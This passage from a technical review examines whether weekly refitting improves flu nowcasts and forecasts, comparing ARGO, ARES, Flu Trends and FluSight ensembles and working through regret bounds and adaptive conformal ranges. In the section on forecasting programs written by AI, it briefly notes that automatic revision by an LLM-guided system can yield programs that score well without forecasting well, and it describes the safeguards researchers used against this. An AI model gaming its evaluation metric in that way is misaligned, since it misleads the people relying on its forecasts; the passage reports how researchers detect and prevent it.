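| 4 weeks | 0.137 | 0.082 | 52.7% |
| 8 weeks | 0.094 | 0.069 | not given |
| 16 weeks | 0.095 | 0.075 | 21.3% |
| 32 weeks | 0.095 | 0.067 | 16.0% |
| All 194 weeks, in hindsight | 0.086 | 0.062 | 14.4% |

The 52.7% reduction for the shortest window mostly reflects a poor baseline, not a benefit of adapting quickly. Four weeks of data are too few to fit an ARIMA model, so adding the search data reduced the error a lot. Of the models that used only earlier data, the one with the 32-week window and Flu Trends had the lowest median error. Both models in each row adapt every week, so the reductions measure the value of the search data, not of refitting.

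The last row is the closest thing in the study to a fixed model. Preis and Moat fitted one set of coefficients to the whole period, and its median error is lower than that of any weekly refit. The comparison is unfair because this model was fitted to the same weeks it was tested on, but with only about seven coefficients and 194 weeks, that advantage should be small. The coefficients therefore probably did not need to change in ordinary weeks. The median error is a poor measure of how the model performed in the extraordinary weeks of January 2013.

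The ARGO study has the most complete comparison. Yang and colleagues made estimates for every week from the end of March 2009 to July 2015 and divided each model's RMSE by that of the naive forecast. A value below 1 means the model had a smaller error than the naive forecast. The last column gives the naive forecast's error in percentage points.

| Period | ARGO | 2014 method | Flu Trends and three past weeks | Three past weeks only | Flu Trends | Naive forecast, in points |
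|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole period | 0.608 | 0.915 | 0.912 | 0.957 | 2.216 | 0.348 |
| Swine flu 2009 | 0.640 | 0.833 | 0.580 | 0.813 | 0.773 | 0.600 |
| 2010–11 | 0.596 | 0.881 | 0.602 | 0.794 | 1.110 | 0.339 |
| 2011–12 | 0.807 | 2.027 | 1.382 | 1.051 | 3.023 | 0.163 |
| 2012–13 | 0.687 | 1.090 | 1.279 | 1.191 | 4.451 | 0.499 |
| 2013–14 | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.993 | 0.969 | 0.986 | 0.350 |
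| 2014–15 | 0.438 | 0.663 | 0.906 | 0.928 | 0.700 | 0.465 |

ARGO has the lowest error in every regular season and the second lowest in the swine flu outbreak. Yang and colleagues estimate that the 2014 method's mean squared error was 2.02 times ARGO's (95% interval 1.36 to 2.83), which means ARGO's RMSE was about 30% lower.

They also report other measures for the whole period. The first two columns below are again relative to the naive forecast, and the last shows how well a model's week-to-week changes match the official ones.

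| Model | Mean absolute error | Mean percentage error | Correlation | Correlation of weekly changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARGO | 0.649 | 0.787 | 0.986 | 0.758 |
| 2014 method | 1.052 | 1.381 | 0.971 | 0.690 |
| Flu Trends and three past weeks | 0.888 | 1.037 | 0.967 | 0.512 |
| Three past weeks only | 0.925 | 1.003 | 0.964 | 0.385 |
| Flu Trends | 1.834 | 1.937 | 0.875 | 0.706 |
| Naive forecast | 1 | 1 | 0.961 | 0.436 |

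ARGO is the only model that beats the naive forecast on percentage error, which gives more weight to weeks with little flu. The last column shows the benefit of using search data. A model that uses only past flu levels follows the official series closely but reacts late, so it matches the weekly changes poorly. Flu Trends, despite its large errors, was much better at indicating whether flu was rising or falling.

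Every model in these tables except Flu Trends and the naive forecast was refitted weekly on the same two-year window. (Yang and colleagues cite the 2007 clinic-count study by Burkom and colleagues for the window.) Refitting therefore can't explain why ARGO did better than the other refitted models. The regression on three past weeks was refitted the same way and was only 4% better than the naive forecast.

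Most of ARGO's lead could come from combining two kinds of information. Suppose that the errors of the search-only model (0.915) and the past-flu model (0.957) were independent. A plain average of their estimates would then have a relative error of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{0.915^2 + 0.957^2} = 0.66$$

which is close to ARGO's 0.608. The real errors are probably not independent, and ARGO has 52 past values instead of three, so this is only a rough check. Still, it shows that two mediocre estimates can make a good one without any change in how often the program refits them.

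The model that added Flu Trends to three past weeks also had both kinds of information, but its error was 0.912. It was the best model in 2009 but worse than the naive forecast in 2012–13. A weekly refit could lower the weight of Flu Trends as a whole, but it could not separate the search terms that had gone wrong from those that still worked. The refitted combination still had a much lower relative error that season than Flu Trends alone, 1.279 compared with 4.451, though some of that improvement must come from the past flu levels.

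### Better data in ARES, and the region where it failed

ARES used doctors' records instead of searches. The company athenahealth keeps electronic records for more than 72,000 healthcare providers, and by Monday it could count the previous week's patients. Santillana and colleagues used three of its weekly counts: visits with a flu diagnosis, visits for ILI, and a broader group that also included unspecified viral illness. The model has 11 predictors: each count for the current week and the two weeks before it, plus the two latest official figures.

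They fitted these with a support vector machine, which in the linear version they chose is still a weighted sum of the predictors. It differs from least squares in what it minimizes:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j w_j^2 + C\sum_{s}\max\big(0,\ |y_s - \hat y_s| - \varepsilon\big)$$

Errors smaller than $\varepsilon$ add nothing to the loss, and larger ones count in proportion to their size instead of their square, so extreme weeks affect the weights $w_j$ less. Santillana and colleagues set $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $C = 1$ and re-estimated the weights every week. The first fit used two and a half years of data, and the estimates run from January 2012 to June 2015.

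Nationally, ARES had an RMSE of 0.10 points and a correlation of 0.996. A regression on the two latest official figures had roughly three times the error, and Flu Trends had an RMSE of 0.96. ARES also got the week and height of the national peak right in all three seasons. Both ARES and the regression were trained on revised CDC figures, an advantage Flu Trends did not have.

Much of this accuracy comes from athenahealth's records, which count patients with nearly the same symptoms that CDC counts, while a search only suggests that someone may be ill. But combining current data with past official figures also made a large difference, as it did for ARGO. A weekly refitted model that used only athenahealth's ILI rate had two to three times the error of ARES.

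Across the ten health regions, the average RMSE was 0.26. In Region 4, in the Southeast, ARES more than halved the error of the two-term regression, and in Region 9, which includes California, it lowered it by 20%. In Region 7 (Iowa, Kansas, Missouri and Nebraska), ARES did worse than the regression, with an RMSE of 0.51 against 0.40. Santillana and colleagues suggest this is because athenahealth has too few facilities there.

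In Region 7, ARES had a larger error than the simpler model it contains, over three and a half years of weekly refits. Giving the nine athenahealth predictors a weight of zero would have reduced ARES to that simpler model, which uses only the two official figures. Refitting can reduce the weight of a poor data source only as far as the training data reveal the problem. With a small, erratic sample of patients, the predictors may look useful in the training weeks but be misleading in the next one.

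### The few direct tests

Few epidemic studies have measured the effect of refitting by running one model twice on the same data, once with fixed coefficients and once with updates. In the PatchTST experiment by Jafari and colleagues, refitting every 10 weeks lowered the RMSE of flu forecasts by about 2%.

In a second test, *EpiEvolve* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to predict whether COVID-19 hospital admissions in each US state would rise, fall or stay stable, with five possible answers. The training data ended in May 2021. The test then replayed 81 weeks up to December 2022, during which several new variants took over. One version of the model kept its weights fixed, another had them updated periodically as outcomes came in, and a third kept them fixed but had a memory. Each week, the program stored the third version's forecasts, the outcomes and a sentence about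 what had gone wrong, and later added the most relevant cases and rules to the model's input.

| Dominant variant | Fixed | Periodically updated | Fixed, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late Alpha to Delta | 58.7% | 58.7% | 62.4% |
| Omicron BA.1 | 71.3% | 70.0% | 75.1% |
| Omicron BA.2 | 64.2% | 62.5% | 68.7% |
| Omicron BA.5 | 43.1% | 46.0% | 56.3% |
| Omicron BQ.1 | 45.6% | 49.0% | 58.2% |
| Whole period | 56.1% | 56.6% | 62.9% |
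| Weeks to recover after a new variant | 5 | 5 | 2 |

Updating the weights raised overall accuracy by half a percentage point, or about 20 of 4,050 forecasts. It lowered accuracy slightly at first and raised it by about three points in the last two periods, when the original training data were oldest. This pattern would make sense if every update adds noise, and the benefit outweighs that noise only once the old coefficients are far enough off. Updating did not help accuracy recover faster after a new variant appeared.

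Past errors were much more useful as inputs than as training data. One reason may be that a language model with 14 billion parameters learns little from a few weeks of outcomes, a problem a regression would not have. The test was also retrospective, and the language model is several years newer than the epidemic. Its training text may therefore have described these waves, though all three versions would have shared that advantage.

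The third comparison comes from *A prospective real-time transfer learning approach to estimate influenza hospitalizations*, in which Meyer, Lu and colleagues (2025) forecast flu hospital admissions in 2023–24 with several versions of LightGBM, a method based on decision trees. Two versions differ only in whether their data end in June 2022 or June 2023. A third uses the older data but has twice as many steps to find good settings. The table gives RMSE relative to the naive forecast.

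| Weeks ahead | Data to June 2022 | Data to June 2023 | Data to June 2022, longer search for settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.15 | 0.97 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

An extra season of data lowered the error by 7 to 16% at the first three horizons and raised it by 6% at the fourth. But a longer search for model settings also changed the four-week error by 8%, so differences of that size can arise without new data. The added season was the first after the pandemic with reported admissions from every state. Most of the earlier training data were estimates, so the gain reflects better data as well as newer data.

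ARES provides a smaller piece of evidence. Its settings ($C$ and $\varepsilon$) stayed fixed in the published test, but a live version on the HealthMap website reselected them as data arrived. Santillana and colleagues report that the two versions were similarly accurate, with the live one perhaps slightly better.

None of these tests covers a regression on search terms, the kind of model for which epidemiologists adopted weekly refitting. The closest evidence is still Google's own recalculation of its estimates for five weeks in 2012–13, in which retraining the model once removed about half of the error.

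### Failure and recovery

One argument for weekly refitting is that models recovered quickly from errors. The 2014 model estimated the 2012–13 peak at 7.7%, while the official figure was 6.1%. Its coefficients shifted two weeks later, when the program received the official figure.

The season's overall error suggests that the estimates took longer to recover. An RMSE of 0.9 over 32 weeks means the squared errors total about 26, and a miss of 1.6 points contributes only 2.6 of that. Most of the error must come from larger misses in other weeks or from many moderate ones.

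Yang and colleagues found that ARGO was one week late at the same peak, the 2014 method two weeks late and Flu Trends about four. ARGO and the 2014 method had the same refitting schedule in this comparison, so the schedule does not explain the one-week difference between them. The most likely explanation is that ARGO also uses past flu levels, which limit how far a surge in searches can raise its estimate.

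The same past flu levels made ARGO's estimate too low in the week ending 2 May 2009, at the start of the swine flu outbreak. The estimate recovered a week later, which could have been because the model was refitted or because its inputs now included the new official figure.

A larger experiment found that a weekly refit can also go wrong in an ordinary winter. Osthus, Daughton and Priedhorsky (2019), in *Even a good influenza forecasting model can benefit from internet-based nowcasts*, started from a forecasting model that used only CDC's data and had beaten every entry in two national forecasting contests. They ran it in three versions:

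- The first had only the official figures, which end a week before the forecast.
- The second filled the missing week with a nowcast from 573 Google search terms, using a LASSO that they refitted every week on two to three seasons of data.
- The third filled it with the final official figure, which no real forecaster would have had.

The test covers five seasons, the whole country and ten regions, with CDC's data as they stood on each date. The score is based on the probability $p$ that a forecast gave to values close to the outcome, such as ILI within half a percentage point:

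$$\text{skill} = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\Big)$$

This is the geometric mean of the probabilities, so a few very confident mistakes can lower it a lot. The skill was 0.368 without a nowcast, 0.402 with one, and 0.442 with the perfect figure. The search data gave this model a little under half the benefit of the perfect figure. Osthus and colleagues note that the 0.034 gain from the nowcast was roughly the distance between seventh and first place in the 2016–17 contest. The benefit was largest for forecasts one week ahead and small for the timing and height of the peak, even with the perfect figure.

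In December and early January, the forecasts with search data were worse than those without. Flu usually rises fastest in these weeks, when a hospital most needs a good estimate. Osthus and colleagues conclude that the nowcasts were biased then, despite the weekly refits. They do not explain the bias, but holidays change both how people search and when they see a doctor, and a refit in December mostly uses data from other times of the year.

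Real-time forecasts in Germany had a similar problem. *Multi-model forecasting of respiratory disease activity in Germany during the 2024–2025 season* (Schienle, 2026) reports that nowcasts generally did well, but that the Christmas break made some of them too high in early January. Many models also forecast that severe respiratory infections would peak in late January, but hospital admissions kept rising until mid-February.

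### Live forecasts and weekly weights

Most of the evidence so far is retrospective, but some comes from FluSight, a comparison CDC has run since 2013 in which research teams submit flu forecasts before anyone knows the outcome. Meyer and colleagues took part in 2022–23 and 2023–24, finishing fourth and then second among 20 teams.

Their main problem was a lack of data. FluSight had switched from ILI to hospital admissions, which all 50 states had reported only since 2020. They used a regression to estimate ten earlier seasons of admissions from ILI. It explained only about half of the variation, and its peaks were too low, but the extra history still helped far more than refitting has in any test. In a retrospective comparison for 2022–23, an ARIMA model trained with it had 0.85 times the naive forecast's error one week ahead and 0.78 times four weeks ahead. Without it, the same kind of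 model had 1.21 and 1.78 times the naive error.

What they re-estimated each week was how to combine their models. The combined forecast was

$$\tilde y_t = \sum_i \alpha_i\,\hat y_t^{(i)} + \beta\,(y_{t-1} - \tilde y_{t-1})$$

where the weights $\alpha_i$ add up to one and favor the models that did best over the previous six weeks. The second term corrects part of the last error. They set $\beta$ to 0.1 in the first season and dropped the correction in the second.

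The weekly weights did not clearly help. In 2022–23, the ARIMA model alone, fitted to data from before October 2022, was more accurate than the combination at two, three and four weeks ahead. At three weeks, its relative error was 0.81, against 0.91 for the combination. The scores cover slightly different places and weeks, so a small difference would mean little, but this one is fairly large.

CDC has examined the same question with forecasts from all the teams. Its official ensemble takes the median of the submitted forecasts and gives every team the same weight. Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, recalculated three seasons with weights based on each team's accuracy over the previous two, four or six weeks. If $r_m$ is the recent error score of model $m$ relative to a baseline, its weight is

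$$w_m = \frac{e^{-\theta r_m}}{\sum_{k} e^{-\theta r_k}}$$

With $\theta = 0$, all models count equally. With $\theta = 2$, a model with a score of 0.8 gets 2.2 times the weight of one with 1.2. Each week the program chose the $\theta$ that would have worked best in the training window, and no model could have more than 30% of the weight. The program thus refitted only the weights and left the models themselves to the teams.

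The table shows the national results as error scores relative to the unweighted median, so values below 1 are better.

| Method and training window | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted median, 2 weeks | 1.10 | 1.02 | 0.91 |
| Weighted median, 4 weeks | 0.97 | 1.11 | 0.95 |
| Weighted median, 6 weeks | 0.97 | 0.91 | 1.08 |
| Weighted mean, 2 weeks | 2.32 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Weighted mean, 4 weeks | 3.53 | 1.05 | 0.82 |
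| Weighted mean, 6 weeks | 3.59 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

At least one weighted version beat the unweighted median in every season, but the best one was different each time. In 2022–23 the four-week median narrowly beat the six-week one. A forecaster who always picked the previous season's winner would have used the four-week median in 2023–24 and done 11% worse than the unweighted median, then used the six-week median in 2024–25 and done 8% worse. The differences were smaller for states, where all six weighted versions beat the unweighted median in 2022–23 but only the two with two-week windows did in 2024–25.

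Frutos and colleagues suggest that short windows suit erratic seasons such as 2024–25, which had several peaks, while long windows suit steady ones. That is plausible, but a forecaster in November does not know which kind of season is coming. The weights also have to be estimated from scratch each autumn because the participating models change, so they are unavailable for the first six weeks. Frutos and colleagues consider the unweighted median the safer choice for now. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* finds that CDC's ensemble ranked among the top forecasts every year, while no single type of model was consistently best.

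Some models in these comparisons take in new figures without re-estimating their parameters. Lessler (2026), in *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting*, treats a flu season as an image, with weeks along one side and places along the other. A network trained on real and simulated seasons fills in the missing weeks from the known ones. Its live FluSight forecasts improved substantially between 2022 and 2025, although by the last season they were somewhat overconfident. Chronos-2 also adapts to new figures through its inputs. Ansari and colleagues compared it with the European ensemble and recommend adding it to existing ensembles, especially where specialist teams are scarce or need a long time to calibrate their models.

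### Forecasting programs written by AI

A weekly refit doesn't change a model's form, but in 2025–26 researchers used a revised version of ERA, Google's system for writing forecasting programs, to develop the form itself. *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system tests its programs and keeps revising the promising ones. The researchers combined the resulting programs into an ensemble and submitted its forecasts for influenza, COVID-19 and RSV in real time.

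The ensemble consistently matched or beat CDC's ensembles and, as Bracher and Funk confirm, topped the live rankings for all three diseases. Unlike ERA's earlier retrospective lead, this result cannot come from data revisions, because the researchers had to submit their forecasts before the data were revised. CDC published its *FluSight 2025-2026 Evaluation* (2026) on 30 September 2026, and Shamsi (2026) reported in *Google's AI ranks #1 for predicting flu hospitalizations* that Google's model had come first for flu admissions.

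The system also worked for RSV, which had little past data to learn from. However, automatic revision can produce programs that score well without forecasting well. In retrospective experiments, Martinson and colleagues prevented this by measuring errors on a logarithmic scale. They also had an automated judge check that each program followed the epidemiological theory it was supposed to implement.

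The live test is strong evidence that a language model can write competitive forecasting programs, but it does not isolate the effect of refitting them. It also covers only one season, and Bracher and Funk caution that the relative performance of forecasting models can change markedly over time.

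## What refitting guarantees and what it does not

Almost none of the epidemic studies compared a refitted model with a fixed copy of it, so the case for refitting rests on reasoning and theorems. The reasoning depends on conditions that often fail in an epidemic. Some of the theorems hold for any data, but they concern averages over long periods and guarantee little about any particular week.

### Five premises

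The argument that refitting makes this week's estimate more accurate needs five things to be true:

1. The relation between the predictors and flu has changed since the last fit.
2. Recent data show the new relation.
3. Those data arrive in time and are sound.
4. There are enough of them to estimate the new relation.
5. The new relation still holds in the week being estimated.

When a model misses badly, the relation it estimates often hasn't changed. The miss can come from noise in the official figure or from the lack of an important predictor. One set of coefficients that Preis and Moat fitted in hindsight to nearly four years of data did better than their weekly refits. But a forecaster can't know in advance which years will be like 2012–13, and refitting a stable relation on a long window reduces accuracy only slightly. In Pesaran and Timmermann's simulations, guarding against a break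 that never came reduced accuracy by two or three percent. Refitting is therefore worthwhile even if the relation changes only now and then, provided that the changes are large.

Even after a real change, recent data may not show it. A regression can measure how searches respond to illness only in weeks when both vary, and in summer they hardly do. The variance of an estimated slope is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\sum_s (x_s - \bar x)^2}$$

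where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise and $\bar x$ the average of the predictor. If a search index has a standard deviation of 2 in summer and 20 in winter, a slope estimated from summer weeks has 100 times the variance of one estimated from as many winter weeks. When people change their habits in June, a program with a two-year window can refit all summer and still start the next flu season with roughly last winter's slope. In defense of refitting, a wrong slope does little harm in summer, since it matters only when the index moves far from its average. The harm comes when flu starts to rise.

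Refitting cannot correct an error before the observation that reveals it arrives. In the earlier example of a changed search habit, the index stood at 40 in week 11, as it always had. The data available that week were compatible both with an ILI of 4.0%, which the old habit implied, and with the true value of 2.4%. Any method, whether a LASSO, a Kalman filter or a neural network, must give the same estimate in both cases, so it is off by at least 0.8 points in one of them. Faster data, such as doctors' records like those in ARES, might have shown the fall in week 11, but a fixed model with the same records would benefit too. Revisions are easier to deal with than delay, at least when they follow a pattern, because a forecaster can train the model on past figures as they stood when they were as new as the latest ones.

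The amount of data also limits what refitting can do. Estimating $p$ coefficients from $L$ weeks of data adds about $p\sigma^2/L$ to the squared error. For 14 coefficients, the average number of search terms that ARGO keeps, this is 13% of the noise variance with 104 weeks of data. But four weeks after a change, only four observations reflect the new relation, too few to determine 14 coefficients. The best remedy is to estimate fewer parameters. If people search twice as much as before with every term, a single multiplier on the old model corrects the estimate, and estimating that multiplier from four weeks of data adds an error of only a quarter of the noise variance. This works only if the change affected all terms alike.

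Finally, the relation may no longer hold by the time the model has learned it. Suppose that ILI is 4.0% every week, the search index is normally 40, and official figures arrive one week late. A news story then doubles the index to 80 for one week. The model again has one slope and no intercept.

| Model | Error in the week of the panic | Error afterwards | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
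| Fixed | +4.0 | 0 | 16.0 |
| Refitted, 1-week window | +4.0 | −2.0 for 1 week | 20.0 |
| Refitted, 4-week window | +4.0 | −1.1 for 4 weeks | 21.2 |
| Refitted, 104-week window | +4.0 | −0.07 for 104 weeks | 16.6 |

Refitting does not improve the estimate for the week of the panic, and it makes the estimates for the following weeks worse. Least squares weights each week by the square of its index, so the panic week affects the fit four times as much as an ordinary week. A long window reduces this effect, but it would also dilute the evidence of a lasting change.

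### How long a change must last

A simple model shows when a correction pays. Let the model's estimates contain a disturbance with variance 1, and let a share $\phi$ of it carry over from each week to the next, on average. A program that subtracts the whole of the error from $d$ weeks ago is left with a variance of

$$2\,(1-\phi^{d})$$

This is below 1 only if $\phi^d$ is more than one half, so the correction helps only if more than half of the disturbance remains after the delay. With a two-week delay, the variance falls to 0.38 if $\phi = 0.9$ but rises to 1.5 if $\phi = 0.5$, in which case the forecaster would have done better without the correction.

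Subtracting only the fraction $\phi^d$ of the old error is safer. It leaves a variance of $1-\phi^{2d}$, which is 0.34 in the first case and 0.94 in the second. If $\phi$ is known, this correction never increases the variance, but it may barely reduce it.

The series 1, −1, 1, −1 is the extreme case, with $\phi = -1$. A model refitted to the last value alone is always off by 2, while a constant estimate of zero is always off by 1. The refitted model therefore has four times the squared error, even though it is as up to date as possible. If the figures arrived a week later, the same model would always be right, because each value equals the one from two weeks earlier.

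El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, study a similar question for forecast ranges. They divide the delay by the time over which the dependence between errors fades. In simulations where each error carried over a constant share of the previous one, as in the model above, this ratio largely explained how well the ranges performed. It explained less when the process jumped between regimes. The effect of a two-week delay thus depends on how long the change being tracked lasts. The delay hardly matters for a change in Google's results page that lasts for years, but it is too long to correct forecasts during a scare that lasts ten days.

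### What more data guarantee

If the relation is stable, the predictors keep varying and the official figures are final, refitting on all past data brings the coefficients ever closer to those with the smallest long-run average squared error. After $n$ weeks, the expected squared error exceeds the smallest attainable by about $p\sigma^2/n$.

A rolling window stops this progress, because $n$ never exceeds the window length. ARGO's excess therefore stays at about 13% of the noise variance, though this figure is rough because the LASSO also shrinks the coefficients. A penalty can have a similar effect if it doesn't weaken relative to the growing amount of data. Even without these limits, refitting can only approach the best coefficients for the chosen formula.

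### Regret

A different kind of theorem needs no stable relation. It compares a forecaster who refits as the data come in with one who knew the whole series from the start but had to choose a single set of coefficients. The difference between their total squared errors is the *regret*:

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}(y_t - \hat y_t)^2 \;-\; \min_{b}\,\sum_{t=1}^{T}(y_t - b\cdot x_t)^2$$

Here $\hat y_t$ is the refitted model's estimate for week $t$, and $b\cdot x_t$ is the estimate with fixed coefficients $b$, as in an ordinary regression.

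Zhdanov and Vovk (2009), in *Competing with Gaussian linear experts*, prove a bound for ridge regression, which is least squares with a squared ($L_2$) penalty of strength $a$. The program refits it on all past data at every step. If the outcomes lie between $-Y$ and $Y$, the predictors lie between $-X$ and $X$, and the program cuts off any estimate outside the range of the outcomes, then

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(y_t-\hat y_t)^2 \;\le\; \min_b\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T}(y_t-b\cdot x_t)^2 + a\lVert b\rVert^2\Big) + 4Y^2\,p\,\ln\!\Big(1+\frac{TX^2}{a}\Big)$$

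where $\lVert b\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared coefficients. The inequality assumes nothing about where the data come from. They can drift, jump or come from someone who wants the forecaster to fail.

The last term grows only with the logarithm of $T$, so the average excess per week goes to zero. The logarithm comes from the error in estimating the coefficients. Gaillard, Gerchinovitz and colleagues (2018), in *Uniform regret bounds over R^d for the sequential linear regression problem*, explain that no method can estimate $p$ coefficients from $t$ observations with a squared error much below the order of $p/t$. Adding this up over all weeks gives $p\,(1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1T)$, or roughly $p\ln T$. They use this argument to show that every forecaster has regret of at least about this order on some series.

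For flu, the theorem gives a weak guarantee. If ILI lies between 0 and 8%, subtracting 4 from every figure gives $Y = 4$. With one predictor between −1 and 1 and $a = 1$, the last term is 398 after 500 weeks, or 0.80 per week. This term alone would allow an RMSE of 0.9 points even if the best fixed coefficients made no errors. After 5,000 weeks, almost a century, it falls to 0.11 per week. With 100 search terms as predictors and 500 weeks, the bound allows an excess of 80 per week, although no squared error can exceed 64.

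The Vovk–Azoury–Warmuth forecaster, a variant of this method, reduces the 4 in $4Y^2$ to 1. It fits the coefficients as if the current week were already in the training data with an outcome of zero, which pulls its forecast toward zero. With 100 terms, the bound is still 20 per week, whereas forecasting 4% every week would give a squared error of at most 16. The bound also depends on the size of the predictors and on the penalty. *Self-Normalized Martingales and Uniform Regret Bounds for Linear Regression* (2026) points out that the standard bound becomes trivial as the penalty goes to zero.

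These are worst cases, and a real program will usually do far better. The theorem is also limited to ridge regression on an expanding window, so it doesn't cover ARGO, which uses LASSO on a rolling window.

### Low regret against a poor benchmark

Even the best fixed coefficients may forecast badly, as two artificial series of 100 weeks show. The first alternates between 1 and −1. The second is −1 for the first 50 weeks and +1 for the last 50. *Online Linear Regression in Dynamic Environments via Discounting* (Jacobsen and Cutkosky, 2024) uses this second series to show the weakness of such bounds. With a constant as the only predictor and almost no penalty, least squares on all past data forecasts the average so far. The table gives total squared errors when there is no reporting delay and every forecaster starts from zero.

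| Forecast | Alternating series | −1 for 50 weeks, then +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always zero (the best fixed value) | 100 | 100 |
| Average of all past values | 107 | 103 |
| Last value | 397 | 5 |

The average has low regret on both series, 7 on one and 3 on the other, but it forecasts the second badly. It has almost reached −1 when the level changes and is still a point too low at the end, whereas repeating the last value is wrong only in the first week and at the change. The regret is small because the benchmark does about as badly. A flu model would have the same problem if people's search habits changed halfway through its history. If an index of 40 means 4.0% ILI in half the weeks and 2.4% in the other half, the best single slope gives 3.2%, which is wrong by 0.8 points every time.

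The last value is by far the better forecast on one series and by far the worse on the other, so neither a short memory nor a long one is safe for all data. On the alternating series, the model has the wrong form. A regression on last week's value would estimate a coefficient of −1 almost at once and make no further errors.

### What delay and drift do to the bound

Late figures weaken the guarantee. If the newest official figure is two weeks old, the program has to make one further estimate before it learns how the last one turned out. Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, extend an older trick for this situation. With a two-week delay, two separate copies of the model take turns, one for even weeks and one for odd weeks. Each copy knows its own last result before its next turn, so the original theorem applies to each. In the example with one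 predictor, the bound becomes

$$2 \times 64 \times \ln(1+250) \approx 707$$

compared with 398 without the extra week.

Throwing away half the data for every estimate is wasteful in practice. But in general, Joulani and colleagues find that delay multiplies the regret if the data can be arbitrary, because the series can change just often enough that each late figure is out of date when it arrives. If the data are independent draws from one unchanging distribution, delay only adds a fixed amount to the regret, because the forecaster is always the same few observations behind. Real flu data lie between these cases.

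Qiu, Esposito and Zhang (2025), in *Exploiting Curvature in Online Convex Optimization with Delayed Feedback*, get a logarithmic bound with a single model and note that the copies perform poorly in experiments. The bound's delay term is at most of the order of the longest delay times $p\ln T$, and can be smaller if the delays are short overall. A delay of a week or two therefore doesn't remove the guarantee against fixed coefficients.

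Drift is worse, because it calls for a different benchmark. *Dynamic regret* compares the forecaster with a sequence of coefficients, $b_1, b_2, \dots, b_T$, that can change every week. Jacobsen and Cutkosky show that ridge regression on all past data can do arbitrarily badly by this measure. If the program discounts old data at the right rate, they prove a bound of the order of

$$\max\big(p\ln T,\ \sqrt{p\,P\,T}\,\big)$$

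where $P$ measures how much the benchmark coefficients change. For each change, it records how much worse the new coefficients would have done on recent data than the old ones. With a few breaks in a long series, $P$ stays small and the average excess per week, $\sqrt{pP/T}$, shrinks with time. With steady drift, $P$ grows in proportion to $T$ and the excess never goes away. Jacobsen and Cutkosky also prove a lower bound of the same form, so no method can do much better on every series.

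The right discount rate depends on $P$, which the forecaster doesn't know beforehand. One algorithm learns the rate from the data as they arrive. An older method sets its discount without knowing $P$, and *Trading-Off Static and Dynamic Regret in Online Least-Squares and Beyond* (2019) shows that tracking a moving benchmark better then means a weaker bound against a fixed one. With the discount at its middle setting, regret against fixed coefficients can grow like $\sqrt T$ instead of $\ln T$. After 500 weeks, $\sqrt T$ is about 22 and $\ln T$ is about 6.

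### Ranges that react to their own misses

Health agencies also want to know how far off an estimate might be, and refitting a model does not guarantee that its stated uncertainty is accurate. In *Adaptive COVID-19 Trajectory Forecasting Using MAB-Inspired Ensemble Weighting* (2026), the 95% ranges of COVID-19 models fitted on growing windows of data contained well under 95% of the outcomes.

Conformal prediction, the method behind the ranges in Zanotti's sales forecasts, bases them on past errors instead. For a 90% range, the program finds the distance within which 90% of recent errors fell and extends the range that far on either side of the new estimate. The guarantee that the range will contain the outcome 90% of the time requires *exchangeable* data, meaning that the order of the observations carries no information, which is far from true in an epidemic. Conformal ranges can still be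 much better than those from textbook formulas. *Fast, Frequentist Estimation of Epidemic Reproduction Numbers* (2026) tests real-time ranges for the reproduction number in a flu simulation. An ordinary 95% range contained the true value 51% of the time. Averaged over six confidence levels, the gap between stated and actual coverage was 42 percentage points for the ordinary ranges and 4 for the best conformal ones. On real flu data, with end-of-season estimates treated as the truth, the gaps were 27 and 4 points.

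Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drop the assumption of exchangeability. They let the program adjust the range after each outcome. If $\alpha$ is the share of misses the forecaster is willing to accept, the program uses a working value $\alpha_t$ in its place and updates it by

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

where $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the range missed the outcome and 0 if it contained it. With $\alpha = 0.10$ and a step size of $\gamma = 0.005$, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.0045, which widens the next range. Each success raises it by 0.0005, so nine successes cancel one miss.

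Gibbs and Candès prove that this keeps the long-run share of misses near its target for any series whatever. Let $m_T$ be the share of misses over the first $T$ periods. If the working value starts at $\alpha$, and $\alpha$ is at most one half, then

$$|m_T-\alpha| \;\le\; \frac1T\Big(1+\frac{1-\alpha}{\gamma}\Big)$$

The proof relies on $\alpha_t$ staying close to the range from 0 to 1. If $\alpha_t$ falls below 0, the program issues an infinitely wide range, which cannot miss, so $\alpha_t$ rises again. If it rises above 1, the program issues an empty range, which must miss, so $\alpha_t$ falls. Since $\alpha_t$ equals its starting value plus $\gamma$ times the accumulated difference between accepted and actual misses, that difference must also stay bounded.

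Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock market volatility, using a model they refitted every day on about five years of prices. Even with daily refitting and a width recalculated from recent errors, the 90% ranges for the mortgage company Fannie Mae covered too few outcomes during the 2008 financial crisis when they kept $\alpha_t$ fixed. When they updated $\alpha_t$, coverage stayed close to 90%. However, they measured coverage over 500 trading days at a time, so a month of poor coverage may not show up in the results.

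### Why a range can still fail at the peak

For flu forecasts, the bound stays loose for years. With a 10% target and a step size of 0.005, it equals $181/T$ after $T$ weeks, which allows the range to miss every time for the first 200 weeks. The bound guarantees a miss rate within ten percentage points of the target only after 1,810 weeks, or about 35 years. A step size of 0.05 reduces this to 190 weeks but makes the ranges change a lot from week to week.

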